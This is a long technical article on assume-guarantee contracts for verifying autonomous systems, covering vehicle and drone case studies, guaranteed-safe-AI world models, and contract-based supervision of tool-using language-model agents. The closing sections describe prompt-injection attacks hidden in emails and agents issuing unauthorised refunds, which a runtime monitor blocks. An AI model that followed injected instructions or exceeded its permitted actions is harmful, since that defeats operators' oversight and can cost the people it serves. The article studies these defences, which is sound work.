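Runs in which the assumption is false satisfy the contract vacuously, so they count as successes. Suppose a contract assumes a dry road, the road is dry in only 10% of runs, and the vehicle crashes in half of those. The contract still holds with 95% probability. To interpret this figure, a reader also needs to know how often the assumption was true, or the success rate among only the runs where it was.

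Probabilistic guarantees for different parts are easy to combine. Suppose detection fails in 0.1% of encounters with obstacles and braking fails in 0.05%. Out of 10,000 encounters, detection fails in 10 and braking in 5, so at most 15 involve a failure. Both parts therefore work in at least 99.85% of encounters. In general, if two guarantees hold with probability at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1.

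This rule gives the worst case, in which the two failures never coincide, so it holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they were independent, the joint success rate would be 0.999 × 0.9995, or 99.85005%, barely above the rule's 99.85%. If every braking failure happened in an encounter where detection also failed, perhaps because heavy rain caused both, the rate would be 99.9%.

Both failure rates have to describe the same encounters. If the camera's maker tested in California and the brakes' maker tested in Norway, the sum of the two rates does not describe either place. The result also applies only to a single encounter, and the chance of a failure grows with the number of encounters.

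### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this bookkeeping for a whole system. The tool extends Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes, such as a road where the weather and the width of the car ahead vary. The engineer divides the system into components, which can be readable code or black boxes, and declares each one's inputs and outputs.

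The contracts use temporal logic over finite runs, so simulation can show whether each run satisfies them. They can refer to anything in the scene, including true distances that no sensor measures. One contract in the paper guarantees that whenever the measured distance is at or below a threshold, the next command is full braking.

The tool accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract:

- Tests. The tool simulates random scenes, counts the runs that satisfy the contract and calculates a lower bound on the probability of success. At 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of bounds calculated in this way would be correct.
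- Proofs. The user supplies a proof in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. If the checker accepts it, the bound is 100%.
- Assumptions. The user states a probability and a confidence, perhaps from a manufacturer's data sheet.

To combine contracts on parts that work together, the tool applies the rule p₁ + p₂ − 1 and multiplies the confidences. Multiplying the confidences requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, but the parts don't have to fail independently. Pacti calculates most of the combined contracts, and the user can prove in Lean the steps Pacti can't handle. The output is an assurance case, a structured argument that traces the final figure back to the evidence.

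Vin and colleagues also introduced an operation called weak merge, which lets a proof cover some scenes and tests cover the rest. If a proof covers a fraction q of scenes and tests give a bound p for the others, the combined bound is q + (1 − q)p. The tool can then use all its simulation time on the scenes without a proof.

#### The emergency-braking example

The first case study is a car that must stay more than 5 m behind the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow, but the camera has no guarantee.

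When both makers' conditions hold, the radar and the laser are each within 0.1 m of the true distance. The median is then also within 0.1 m, whatever the camera reports, because it can be off by more than that only if at least two readings are off by more than that in the same direction. This argument covers 35% of the scenes, and the tool tested the other 65%. Vin and colleagues assumed that the speedometer is accurate and that the brakes slow the car as specified with a probability of at least 99%.

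Eight hours of simulation gave a bound of 95.59% for accurate distance readings. Combining this with the brakes' 99% gives 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%. Without the sensor makers' guarantees, the bound was 91.55%.

#### The drone example

In the second case study, a drone flies along a wall in wind. It senses its position with a satellite receiver and a system that tracks features in camera images. Proofs and assumptions covered the 53% of scenes with good satellite reception and moderate wind, and the tool simulated the remaining 47%. Vin and colleagues had written the car's proofs by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes, and Lean checked them.

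| Example | Simulation time | Bound without the split | Bound with the split | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8 hours | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 8 hours | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

For the car, splitting the scenes gave a better bound after 15 minutes than the other method did after 8 hours. For the drone, it gave a bound of 99.64% after 4 hours, which was also better than the other method's final result.

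#### What produced the improvement

The drone never failed in any simulation. With no failures in n runs, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). Testing the whole system gave 1,752 successful runs, for a bound of 99.61%. With the split, the tool counted 3,718 successes but simulated only 1,738 of them. It counted the other 1,980 without running them because the proof applied in those scenes. The entire improvement came from trusting the assumptions about the sensors and the drone's response to commands in those scenes. If a sensor's maker has overstated its accuracy, more simulation of the remaining scenes won't reveal it.

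Vin and colleagues describe the car comparison as one with testing the whole system, but the detailed results show that the lower bound came from testing whether the distance reading was always within 0.1 m. A car can misjudge a distance by 0.2 m and still keep well clear of the car ahead, so testing the actual safety requirement might have given a much better figure. The drone comparison doesn't have this weakness, because its baseline tested the drone's actual requirement.

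The two sets of car tests also seem to contradict each other. When the tool tested all scenes, 220 of the 3,594 runs it counted failed, or 6.1%. When it tested only the difficult scenes, 197 of 3,643 failed, or 5.4%. If the sensors never fail in the easy scenes, as the proof assumes, the failure rate over all scenes should be about 3.5%. With so many runs, chance is unlikely to explain the higher rate. The simulated sensors may sometimes exceed their guaranteed error even in good conditions, in which case the bound of 94.59% depends on a false assumption. The two sets of tests may also have differed in some other way, and the published totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

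Neither example contains a trained network that processes images. The simulated sensors add a random error to the true value. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work, so the examples show that the method can combine evidence, but not how safe a real car or drone would be.

### When the encounters change

A figure such as 99.85% assumes that future encounters resemble the tested ones. Suppose the delivery vehicle's detection fails in 0.05% of encounters on dry days and 0.55% on wet days. If 10% of encounters happen on wet days, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.55% = 0.1%. If half of them happen on wet days, as in a rainy month, the rate is 0.3%. Even if rain doesn't affect the brakes, the joint bound for the same vehicle falls from 99.85% to 99.65%.

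Engineers call this a distribution shift. In contract terms, the environment no longer satisfies an assumption. If the company has recorded failure rates separately for wet and dry days, it can recalculate the bound from the weather forecast, but it can't do this for a factor it never recorded, such as a new kind of reflective clothing.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, offer a way to test whether an old model still fits a new environment. Their method has three stages:

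1. Divide the possible states into small tiles. For each tile, count how often the perception system makes an error of each size, and calculate an interval for the probability of each error.
2. Have a model checker find the lowest probability of success that any values within those intervals allow.
3. Collect data in the new environment and estimate the error probabilities there. Calculate how likely it is that they lie within the old intervals.

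The result is a two-part statement, such as "with 70% confidence the old model still applies, and if it does, the system succeeds in at least 58% of runs". Wider intervals in the first stage allow more environments but lower the guaranteed success rate, which is the usual trade-off in a contract between a weak assumption and a strong guarantee.

Peper and colleagues tried the method on a simulated agent that has to reach a target using noisy estimates of the target's position. They created ten new environments by adding a constant error to the estimates. The confidence that the model applied was between 65% and 78% in four data sets from the original environment, and 0% in all ten new environments.

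But these changes were very large. The agent always succeeded in the original environment, while its success rate in the changed ones was between 2.5% and 50.5%. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they couldn't conclusively label them as inside or outside the model. The model guaranteed success in only about 58% of runs, so an environment that cut the success rate from 100% to 70% would not have counted as changed. The experiment doesn't show whether the test would detect the early stages of a decline.

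The method could also miss a shift that affects only a few states, because it calculates a confidence for each tile and the experiments report the median. If glare blinds the camera in a tenth of the tiles, the median may barely move. Using the lowest confidence would be safer, and the paper's theorem covers that version, but tiles with little data then make the result too pessimistic to be useful.

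The same researchers also tested a network that uses an image to estimate a car's position along a track 1.8 units long. In one example, moderate noise in the image raised the network's error from 0.01 to 0.25 units. A person would probably still recognise the car easily, so people can't reliably judge whether a network will cope with an image by looking at it.

A system's own behaviour can also cause a shift. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. As it keeps learning, it discovers a shortcut it has rarely visited, which its world model predicts is safe. But the training data contain none of the forklifts that drive there. The robot has moved outside the part of the warehouse that its data cover, although the warehouse itself hasn't changed. Delgrange proposes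 that a verifier mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has more data. The paper sets out a research programme and has no experiments, so how well this would work is still open.

### What a network should pass on

Many of these checks need more information than a network usually supplies. In their 2026 agenda for machines that contain foundation models, Zheng and colleagues list what a neural network should pass to the conventional software that reasons about its output. A network that reports a pedestrian should also supply its evidence, where and when the report is valid, its estimated uncertainty, and the conditions in which such reports are reliable. Both sides also need to agree on units, coordinates and the list of possible objects.

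A measurement's age and accuracy can change what the vehicle should do. Suppose the delivery vehicle's network reports an obstacle at 18 m, and the controller brakes only if the distance is 15 m or less. If the report also includes that the measurement is 0.2 s old and accurate to within 2 m, the controller can calculate that the vehicle has since moved 2 m and that the obstacle is now between 14 and 18 m away. The vehicle should brake at once because the obstacle may already be within 15 m.

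Zheng and colleagues point out that data can have the right format and still be wrong. If the network measures distance from the camera and the controller expects it from the front bumper, 1.5 m further forward, every distance is 1.5 m too long, and a format check won't detect the error. They want engineers to verify conversions like the one from camera to bumper separately, and to keep each contract under version control together with the network and its training data. A company that retrains the network may then only have to check it against the same contract, as with any replacement part.

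They also want components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail. With mud on the lens, a network that can only output "obstacle" or "no obstacle" may well output "no obstacle", and the vehicle continues at 10 m/s. If the network can output "unknown", the controller can stop the vehicle until someone cleans the lens.

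## The boundary of a safety world model written as assumptions, from 2024

A delivery vehicle can stop for a muddy lens because its engineers expected mud. They may not have expected people along the route to learn that the vehicles always stop and to start stepping into the road less carefully. If the vehicle's model has no variable for this change in behavior, the safety proof doesn't cover it.

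*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers prove advanced AI systems safe relative to a model of the world. They would then face the same problem of stating what a proof assumes about its environment, but on a much larger scale. The paper argues that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a system that could do serious harm. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

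### World model, specification and verifier

The framework adds three things to an AI system:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

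Without a world model, a developer can prove statements about inputs and outputs, such as "the software never commands more than 10 m/s", but not that nobody will get hurt, because that depends on what happens after the output.

In the formal definition, the world model m takes a state of the world s and an action a, and returns a set m(s, a) of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. If the set has one member, the model gives exact probabilities. A larger set expresses Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can defend a single probability. A policy is the rule the AI system uses to choose its actions. The specification assigns each combination of a world model and a policy a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability of avoiding a collision. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

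This translates into a contract:

- Assumption: in every state, the real probabilities belong to m(s, a).
- Guarantee: the specification's value lies in the permitted range.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept several kinds of verification, ranging in strength from a test procedure with a known limit on how much it leaves untested to a proof short enough for people to read. For large systems, they recommend dividing the proof among components, and they mention programs that work out both the division and the contracts between components.

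Under the definition, the model should include all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also allow for more than can really happen. Someone has to decide which effects are relevant, but the model can leave out the rest. For example, a machine that must refuse to synthesise dangerous DNA needs a model of how DNA sequences relate to disease, but not a model of traffic.

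### How much of the world to model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked as intended. The examples in the last column apply the ranking to the delivery vehicles.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions are implicit in the training data | A network trained on recorded drives |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A network that generates video of what happens next |
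| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people have proposed | A learned model that must give enough weight to the stopping-distance formula |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities that human experts have fully audited | A traffic model in which engineers have approved every equation |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | A braking model derived from the physics of rubber and asphalt |
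| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the software never commands more than 10 m/s |

One system can use a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Some facts that matter for safety can't be deduced from physical laws alone, such as whether a molecule is toxic, which depends on the state of human cells.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They propose a nondeterministic model, which gives a set of things a person might do without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier has to prove that the specification holds for every action in the set. The delivery vehicle's model could allow a pedestrian to step out at any moment when the vehicle is at least 15 m away. The proof then covers both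 cautious and distracted people, as long as none of them steps out when the vehicle is closer than that. The 15 m limit is an assumption about people that the engineer can state without explaining why they step out.

The framework also calls for models that engineers can audit or monitor while the system runs. If observations contradict the model, a backup controller with a more modest specification and weaker assumptions takes over, as in the Simplex architecture.

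### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set out to build such a system. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) described a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Existing AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. Teams of people would audit the world model, because the whole certification would depend on it.

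A typical certificate in this plan is an assume-guarantee contract in which the assumption is that condition A holds at time t₀, and the guarantee is that the probability of B at time t₁ lies within a certain range.

Possible demonstrations included balancing an electricity grid and managing a supply chain. Dalrymple preferred applications that scientists already understood, that people could measure in enough detail, and that weren't too sensitive to their starting conditions. These are sensible criteria for a first demonstration, but they favour systems whose boundaries are relatively easy to define.

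The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the gatekeeper needed would soon be available anyway, so there was less point in paying a dedicated team to develop them. ARIA stopped the selection for the machine-learning part of the programme shortly before applications closed.

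By May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, had succeeded Dalrymple as its director. In version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published that month, she moves the £18 million meant for machine learning to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. Her second reason for the change is that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

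Neither reason implies that world models of physical or social systems had failed. Version 2.0 still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications. But a firewall handles messages in a known format, so success with one would be little evidence that a street full of pedestrians can be modelled.

Despite the choice of a firewall, the new thesis pays close attention to assumptions. Ammann writes that as computers take over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and check whether incoming observations fit the model. For scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

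### Three assumptions about a missing variable

Suppose the delivery company runs a fleet of vehicles at 10 m/s. Each vehicle detects a pedestrian as soon as they step into the road, and then needs 15 m to stop. Let g be the distance between the vehicle and the pedestrian at the moment of detection. In trials before the launch, g was never below 18 m. The model allows any g of 15 m or more and assumes, as the worst case, that the pedestrian then stands still. From these assumptions, the verifier proves that no vehicle hits anyone.

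The model leaves out people's familiarity with the vehicles, h. We suppose that a higher h can lower g. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar problem with drivers. A million miles without an accident is evidence about the next million only if other drivers don't become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous vehicles.

The designer can put h on the boundary of the model by writing down one of three assumptions:

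- Range: h stays low enough that g never falls below 15 m.
- No influence: what the vehicles do does not change h.
- No effect: h makes no difference to whether a vehicle hits anyone.

#### The range assumption needs measurements

Sensors can't measure familiarity, but the vehicles can record g whenever someone steps out. "g is never below 15 m" is a safety property, so a monitor can report when it fails. An alarm at 17 m would give some warning, provided people's habits change slowly.

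But measurements can't show that g will never fall below 15 m. If the company observes 3,000 representative crossings and g is at least 15 m in all of them, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.1% of crossings break the limit. A fleet that meets 10,000 such crossings a day could have up to about 10 violations a day.

To bring the figure down to one in a million, the company needs about three million crossings without a violation, which takes 300 days. The early records come from people who had barely seen the vehicles, so they are poor evidence of how the same people will behave a year later.

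#### The no-influence assumption needs an experiment

"What the vehicles do does not change h" means that if the fleet had driven differently and everything else outside its control had been the same, people would have become equally familiar with it. The assumptions in earlier sections were sets of traces, so a single recorded run could violate them. This one is a condition on pairs of runs, which computer scientists call a hyperproperty, so a monitor that watches a single fleet in a single city cannot check it.

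If the average g falls from 30 to 27 m in the fleet's first six months, the vehicles may be the cause, or the schools may have closed for the summer and more children may be out on the streets. To tell these explanations apart, the company has to intervene. It could choose 10 of 20 similar districts at random to receive daily deliveries. A test vehicle would measure g in all 20 districts at the start and again after six months.

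Suppose the average falls from 30 to 27 m in the districts with deliveries and from 30 to 29 m in the others. The deliveries then account for about 2 m of the 3 m fall. If that 2 m difference is too large to be due to chance, the no-influence assumption is false.

Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because people walk between districts and six months may be too short to show what happens after three years. The experiment also tests only the driving style that the fleet used. People could learn something new from a software update that makes the vehicles brake earlier, so the company would have to repeat the experiment.

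If the no-influence assumption is true, the designer can keep using data from before the launch, because the fleet's arrival won't have made them out of date. The assumption still doesn't limit h, because a competitor's vehicles could make people just as careless. The designer has to bound changes that have other causes.

The assumption is probably false for this fleet. People have less reason to be careful around vehicles that reliably stop for them, so the fleet gradually undermines its own range assumption, like the controller that kept a depot door shut by parking against it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention proposals to build AI systems with no incentive to influence the outside world. That wouldn't be enough here, since the vehicles can change people's habits without having an incentive to.

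#### The no-effect assumption needs an argument

One test can refute the claim that h makes no difference. On a test track, engineers roll a dummy into the road 12 m in front of a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, and the vehicle hits it. So g matters, and so does anything that lowers it.

Establishing the assumption is much harder, because the designer has to consider every way in which h could lead to a collision. Tests can support parts of the case, but the designer still needs an argument to connect them. On a road with a continuous fence, the designer can argue that pedestrians never reach the vehicles, however familiar they are with the vehicles. This replaces an assumption about pedestrians' habits with one about the fence, which an inspector can check.

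The answer also depends on the specification. People who have got used to the delivery vehicles may step out in front of a lorry whose driver reacts too late. If the specification covers only collisions with the fleet's own vehicles, the lorry accident does not count. But Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gives an example specification that limits the probability of harm to someone who would have been unharmed if the AI system had done nothing. Under that specification, the lorry accident may well count, and a fence along the fleet's own route is no longer enough.

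### Widening the range

A designer who worries about familiarity can allow for a smaller g. This weakens the assumption, so it holds on more streets and for longer, but it also makes the guarantee harder to keep. The table shows the effect for vehicles that react in 0.5 s and brake at 5 m/s².

| Smallest g the model allows | Impact speed if the vehicle travels at 10 m/s | Highest speed that keeps the guarantee |
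|---|---|---|
| 15 m | no collision | 10 m/s |
| 12 m | 5.5 m/s | 8.7 m/s |
| 8 m | 8.4 m/s | 6.7 m/s |
| 5 m | 10 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 0 m | 10 m/s | 0 m/s |

If the designer widens the range and leaves the speed at 10 m/s, the proof fails. The designer can restore the guarantee by slowing the vehicles down. With no lower limit on g, the assumption covers everything people might do and is certainly true, but only a parked vehicle meets the specification, so the guarantee is no longer useful.

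The table also assumes that people step out at the same distance whatever the vehicle's speed. Suppose they instead judge the gap in seconds and are willing to step out 1.2 s ahead of a vehicle. At 10 m/s the designer correctly measures g as 12 m, reads a limit of 8.7 m/s from the table, and slows the fleet to that speed. But slowing the fleet reduces g to 1.2 × 8.7, or about 10.4 m, which is less than the 11.9 m the vehicle needs to stop. The correct limit for a gap of 1.2 s is 7 m/s.

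### The completeness assumption

Even if the designer lists every assumption anyone can think of about grip, detection, braking and familiarity, the proof must also assume that nothing missing from the list can affect the guarantee. Stating this assumption is honest, but an engineer can't test it the way they can measure g, because it doesn't identify anything specific to check.

A proof can't establish that a model leaves out nothing relevant either. It would need a larger model that contains the missing things, and would have to show that they make no difference. The proof would then depend on the larger model being complete. People can search for omissions, with or without AI tools, and will often find some, but there may still be omissions even if they find none.

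Observations can show that a model is incomplete, sometimes before anyone has thought of the missing variable. If the model only allows pedestrians to step out at 15 m or more, and a vehicle records one stepping out at 14 m, the engineer learns that the model is wrong without having considered familiarity. ModelPlex monitors work on the same principle. Engineers can therefore test part of the completeness assumption, namely that the model allows every real run, as recorded in the model's own variables.

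This check can come too late, since the first run that contradicts the model may be the one in which someone gets hurt. It also misses any harm that the model's variables don't describe. When a lorry hits a pedestrian who has grown careless, the collision doesn't appear in the fleet's records, and every recorded run still fits the model.

A model can also predict well and still be incomplete. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, distinguishes between a model that contains enough for its task and one that contains enough for safety. A model that predicts rewards can represent two situations identically even though they differ in a variable that decides which action is safe. For example, a model trained to predict delivery times might do very well without g, because a vehicle that brakes for a pedestrian loses a few seconds whether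 the pedestrian steps out at 18 m or at 14 m. At 14 m, however, the vehicle doesn't stop in time.

A designer can make the completeness assumption more plausible by placing a generous limit on a variable through which many causes act. If the vehicles drive at 5 m/s, the model can allow any g of 5 m or more. As long as g is at least 5 m, it doesn't matter whether people step out early because of familiarity, headphones, alcohol or something nobody has thought of. The designer needs to list every way people can affect the vehicle, but not every reason they might do so. The list of ways is much shorter, but it can still miss something, such as someone throwing a blanket over the sensor.

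### The dispute over models of the real world

Critics of formal verification focus on whether the model matches the world. The LessWrong post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* favours using proofs to make important software more secure, but it repeats Brian Cantwell Smith's 1985 point that proofs provide no assurance that the specification matches the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to a stronger objection, that the world may be too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough. They reply first that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so a poorer model leads to a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. This works when the designer knows where the uncertainty lies, or can at least put wide bounds on its effects, as with g. If the model leaves out the pedestrians' effect on other traffic, the designer has no range to widen.

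They also argue that it must be possible to model the world accurately, because in the most worrying scenarios an AI system carries out complicated plans with high reliability. But the system's knowledge may be spread over billions of numerical weights that no auditor can read, whereas the framework needs a model that people can check. The two models would also have to be accurate about different things. An AI system could run a very profitable delivery fleet without knowing how the fleet changes pedestrians' habits, because its plans don't depend on them, but a safety proof has to include such side effects.

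Their most general reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. The first claim is clearly right. A company that tests its vehicles for a year and then releases them assumes that next year's pedestrians will resemble this year's, though its test report may never mention this. If a contract states that "g is at least 15 m", a regulator can dispute that specific assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other safety-critical industries already require developers to state such assumptions.

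The second half is true only of assumptions that someone wrote down. If nobody thought of familiarity, it is missing from both the contract and the test report. Tests have an advantage here, because during a year of supervised driving the vehicles meet whatever real pedestrians do, for reasons the engineers may never have considered. The verifier covers only what the model allows, but it covers all of it, including combinations too rare to occur in a year of driving.

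Each method therefore covers a weakness of the other, which is a good reason to use both, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. They also use the history of bridge building to argue for investing in theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper understanding of civil engineering later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. Bridge builders had an advantage, however, because a bridge doesn't change wind patterns, whereas an AI system can change its environment.

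### An error rate for each step

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how an imperfect model weakens a guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The model is then right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the real system satisfies the specification with at least that probability.

If ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. A vehicle that makes a decision every 0.1 s reaches 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. To keep the bound at 99% for that long, ε would have to be about one in a million. The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every model error as a system failure, even though many errors would harm nobody.

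One way to improve the figure is to approve the system for a short time and verify it again before letting it continue, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. For 100 steps at ε = 0.0001, the bound is 99%. Over 100 such periods, it falls back to 37% unless the checks between them detect problems with the model and either the system stops or the engineers correct the problems.

The formula holds if ε bounds the probability of an error at each step, given that the model has been right at every earlier step. An average over many steps isn't enough. Suppose the model fails exactly once in every run of 10,000 steps, at a random step. The probability of an error at any given step is 0.0001, so the formula puts the chance of an error-free run at about 37%, but the true chance is zero. A gradual decline in reliability causes a milder version of this problem. If the model is almost certainly right in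 the first week but becomes less reliable every month, an average over the first year understates the risk in the second.

Estimating ε is difficult because neighbouring steps are so similar that they carry much less information than independent ones. If each step were an independent, fair sample of future ones, about three million steps without an error would support a value of one in a million with 95% confidence, and one vehicle completes that many in roughly 83 hours. The estimate would also apply only to the streets, people and plans that the vehicle met in those hours.

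### Plans found by optimization

An AI system that plans with a world model looks for the plan with the best predicted result. According to Wang and colleagues, this can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

Suppose the fleet's planner can choose between 10,000 routes to a customer. For 9,999 of them, the model's predictions are correct, and the journey takes between 30 and 40 minutes. For the last one, the model predicts a safe journey of 25 minutes because its map leaves out a busy school crossing. An engineer who tests a route at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the bad one, so the model's error rate looks very low. But the planner compares all 10,000 routes and always chooses the bad one because its predicted time is the shortest, so the error rate for the routes the vehicle actually follows is 100%.

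The effect grows as the planner searches more. If it compares 10 routes chosen at random, there is a 0.1% chance that the bad one is among them. If it compares 1,000, the chance is 10%. A more powerful planner can therefore make a system less safe even though the model and its measured error rate stay the same.

The direction of the error also matters, because optimization is dangerous when a model's mistakes make bad plans look good. If the map had shown a school crossing that doesn't exist, the route would have looked slower than it is. The planner would have avoided it, and the company would have lost a little time.

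It can also invalidate the experiment on familiarity. Suppose the fleet keeps learning from its own journeys and finds that people wait at the kerb if the vehicles brake as late as possible. This makes deliveries faster, so the planner adopts late braking everywhere. The earlier experiment compared districts with and without vehicles that braked early, so it provides no evidence about how people respond to late braking.

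An engineer should therefore estimate ε from the plans that the optimizer selects, and repeat the estimate whenever the optimizer, its goal or the model changes. The tests have to take place somewhere safe, such as a closed track or a street with a human driver ready to brake, because the model is least reliable on these plans.

Another approach is to limit what the optimizer may choose. Delgrange describes safe policy improvement, which keeps a set of world models consistent with the data. The system may adopt a new policy only if it performs better than the old one in all of them. If no vehicle has driven the 25-minute route, the data are also consistent with a model in which that street is slow or dangerous. The planner then cannot choose the route until someone has collected more data.

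Delgrange notes that these methods need a lot of data and don't yet scale to general environments. They also protect against a missing variable only if some model in the set allows for its effects. If every model treats pedestrians' habits as fixed, a plan can be safe in all of them but unsafe in reality.

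## Contracts for AI agents that act through software tools, from 2025

An AI agent that handles customer refunds has a much narrower interface with the world than a vehicle in traffic. The agent is a large language model, a neural network that generates text, running in a loop with a set of tools, which are programs it can call to do things like look up an order or send money. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result as text for the model's next step. Researchers have recently begun to write contracts for this interface.

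### What a tool call shows

A model's reasoning is hard to inspect, but it affects other systems only through tool calls. A program placed between the model and its tools can record every call exactly and block a call before it runs. The delivery vehicle's grip monitor had neither advantage, because it could measure the available braking only when the vehicle braked.

*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts for devices that agents control. A device can acknowledge a command without carrying it out, and a timeout can follow an action that succeeded. If a refund call times out, the customer may already have the money, and a second call may pay them twice. Each device's contract therefore lists what evidence establishes that an action worked. The agent may not retry an action just because its outcome is unknown.

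### A contract for refunds

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, a program that checks an agent's tool calls against assume-guarantee contracts. (Xiao and Liu work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's open-source software.)

The component is the agent, and its environment includes the tools, the user and any other agents. Contracts consist of yes/no tests on recorded events. The agent decides the results of some tests, such as those on which tool it calls and with what amount, while the environment decides others, such as those on what a tool returns. An assumption may use only tests whose results the environment decides. The same restriction kept a synthesized controller from parking against its door.

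A refund policy could become this contract:

- Assumption: every answer from the company's policy service contains valid authorisation data.
- Guarantee: the agent issues no refund before the policy service has approved one, and no refund exceeds $42.

In temporal logic, the guarantee is ((¬refund U approval) ∨ □¬refund) ∧ □(refund → amount ≤ 42), where U means "until". The part □¬refund covers sessions in which the agent never issues a refund.

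After each event, the contract has one of three values.

| Event | Value of the contract | Response |
|---|---|---|
| After approval, the agent proposes a refund of $40 | Active: neither side has failed | The call runs |
| After approval, the agent proposes a refund of $50 | Fail: the agent has broken the guarantee | ContrAgent rejects the call and tells the agent why |
| The policy service returns invalid data | Idle: the assumption is false | ContrAgent can withhold the answer from the agent |

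A guarantee can also contain "eventually", as in "the agent eventually confirms each refund to the customer". The deadline is then the end of the session. ContrAgent reminds the agent of missing confirmations at that point, and the contract fails if the agent still doesn't send them.

### Blocking and blaming

If ContrAgent enforced only "A implies G", one invalid answer from the policy service would leave the agent free to refund any amount. When running online, it therefore blocks the first event it finds to have permanently violated either A or G. The operator can use the separate verdicts to decide whether to check the policy service or the agent. But if a tool has already sent money, withholding the tool's result doesn't reverse the payment.

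The same contracts can score recorded sessions, but a later failure in the environment can hide an earlier failure by the agent. This happens because the final score depends first on whether the assumption held over the whole session. Suppose an unsupervised agent refunds $500 in minute two and the policy service returns invalid data in minute ten. Under the final score, only the environment is at fault. The same problem arose with the vehicle that hit an obstacle in minute two and was excused because it rained in minute ten. Xiao and colleagues prove that online and recorded verdicts agree for safety guarantees, but only in sessions where the assumption held. An evaluator can avoid the problem by looking for the first failure in the record instead of using the final score.

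### Results on four benchmarks

SOPBench tests agents in seven customer-service domains, such as banking and hotels. In the table, "success" is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks it was kept from carrying out. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and was given 40 tasks per domain.

| Method | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
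|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% | none |
| Policy in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, safety was only 45% with written instructions, while it stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. But Xiao and colleagues compiled the contracts from the benchmark's own procedures, so the test shows that a program applies known rules more reliably than a language model does. It doesn't show that the contracts would capture a real company's policy.

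The contracts did less well on recorded sessions, catching about 75% of 5,435 unsafe sessions from 23 models and only 55% of the 95 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Perfecting the most influential yes/no test raised the overall figure by 0.3 percentage points, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts lacked.

AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email. The next table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-4o. ContrAgent's figures come from replaying recorded sessions, and those for the other defences come from AgentDojo's published results.

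| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Extra time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | none |
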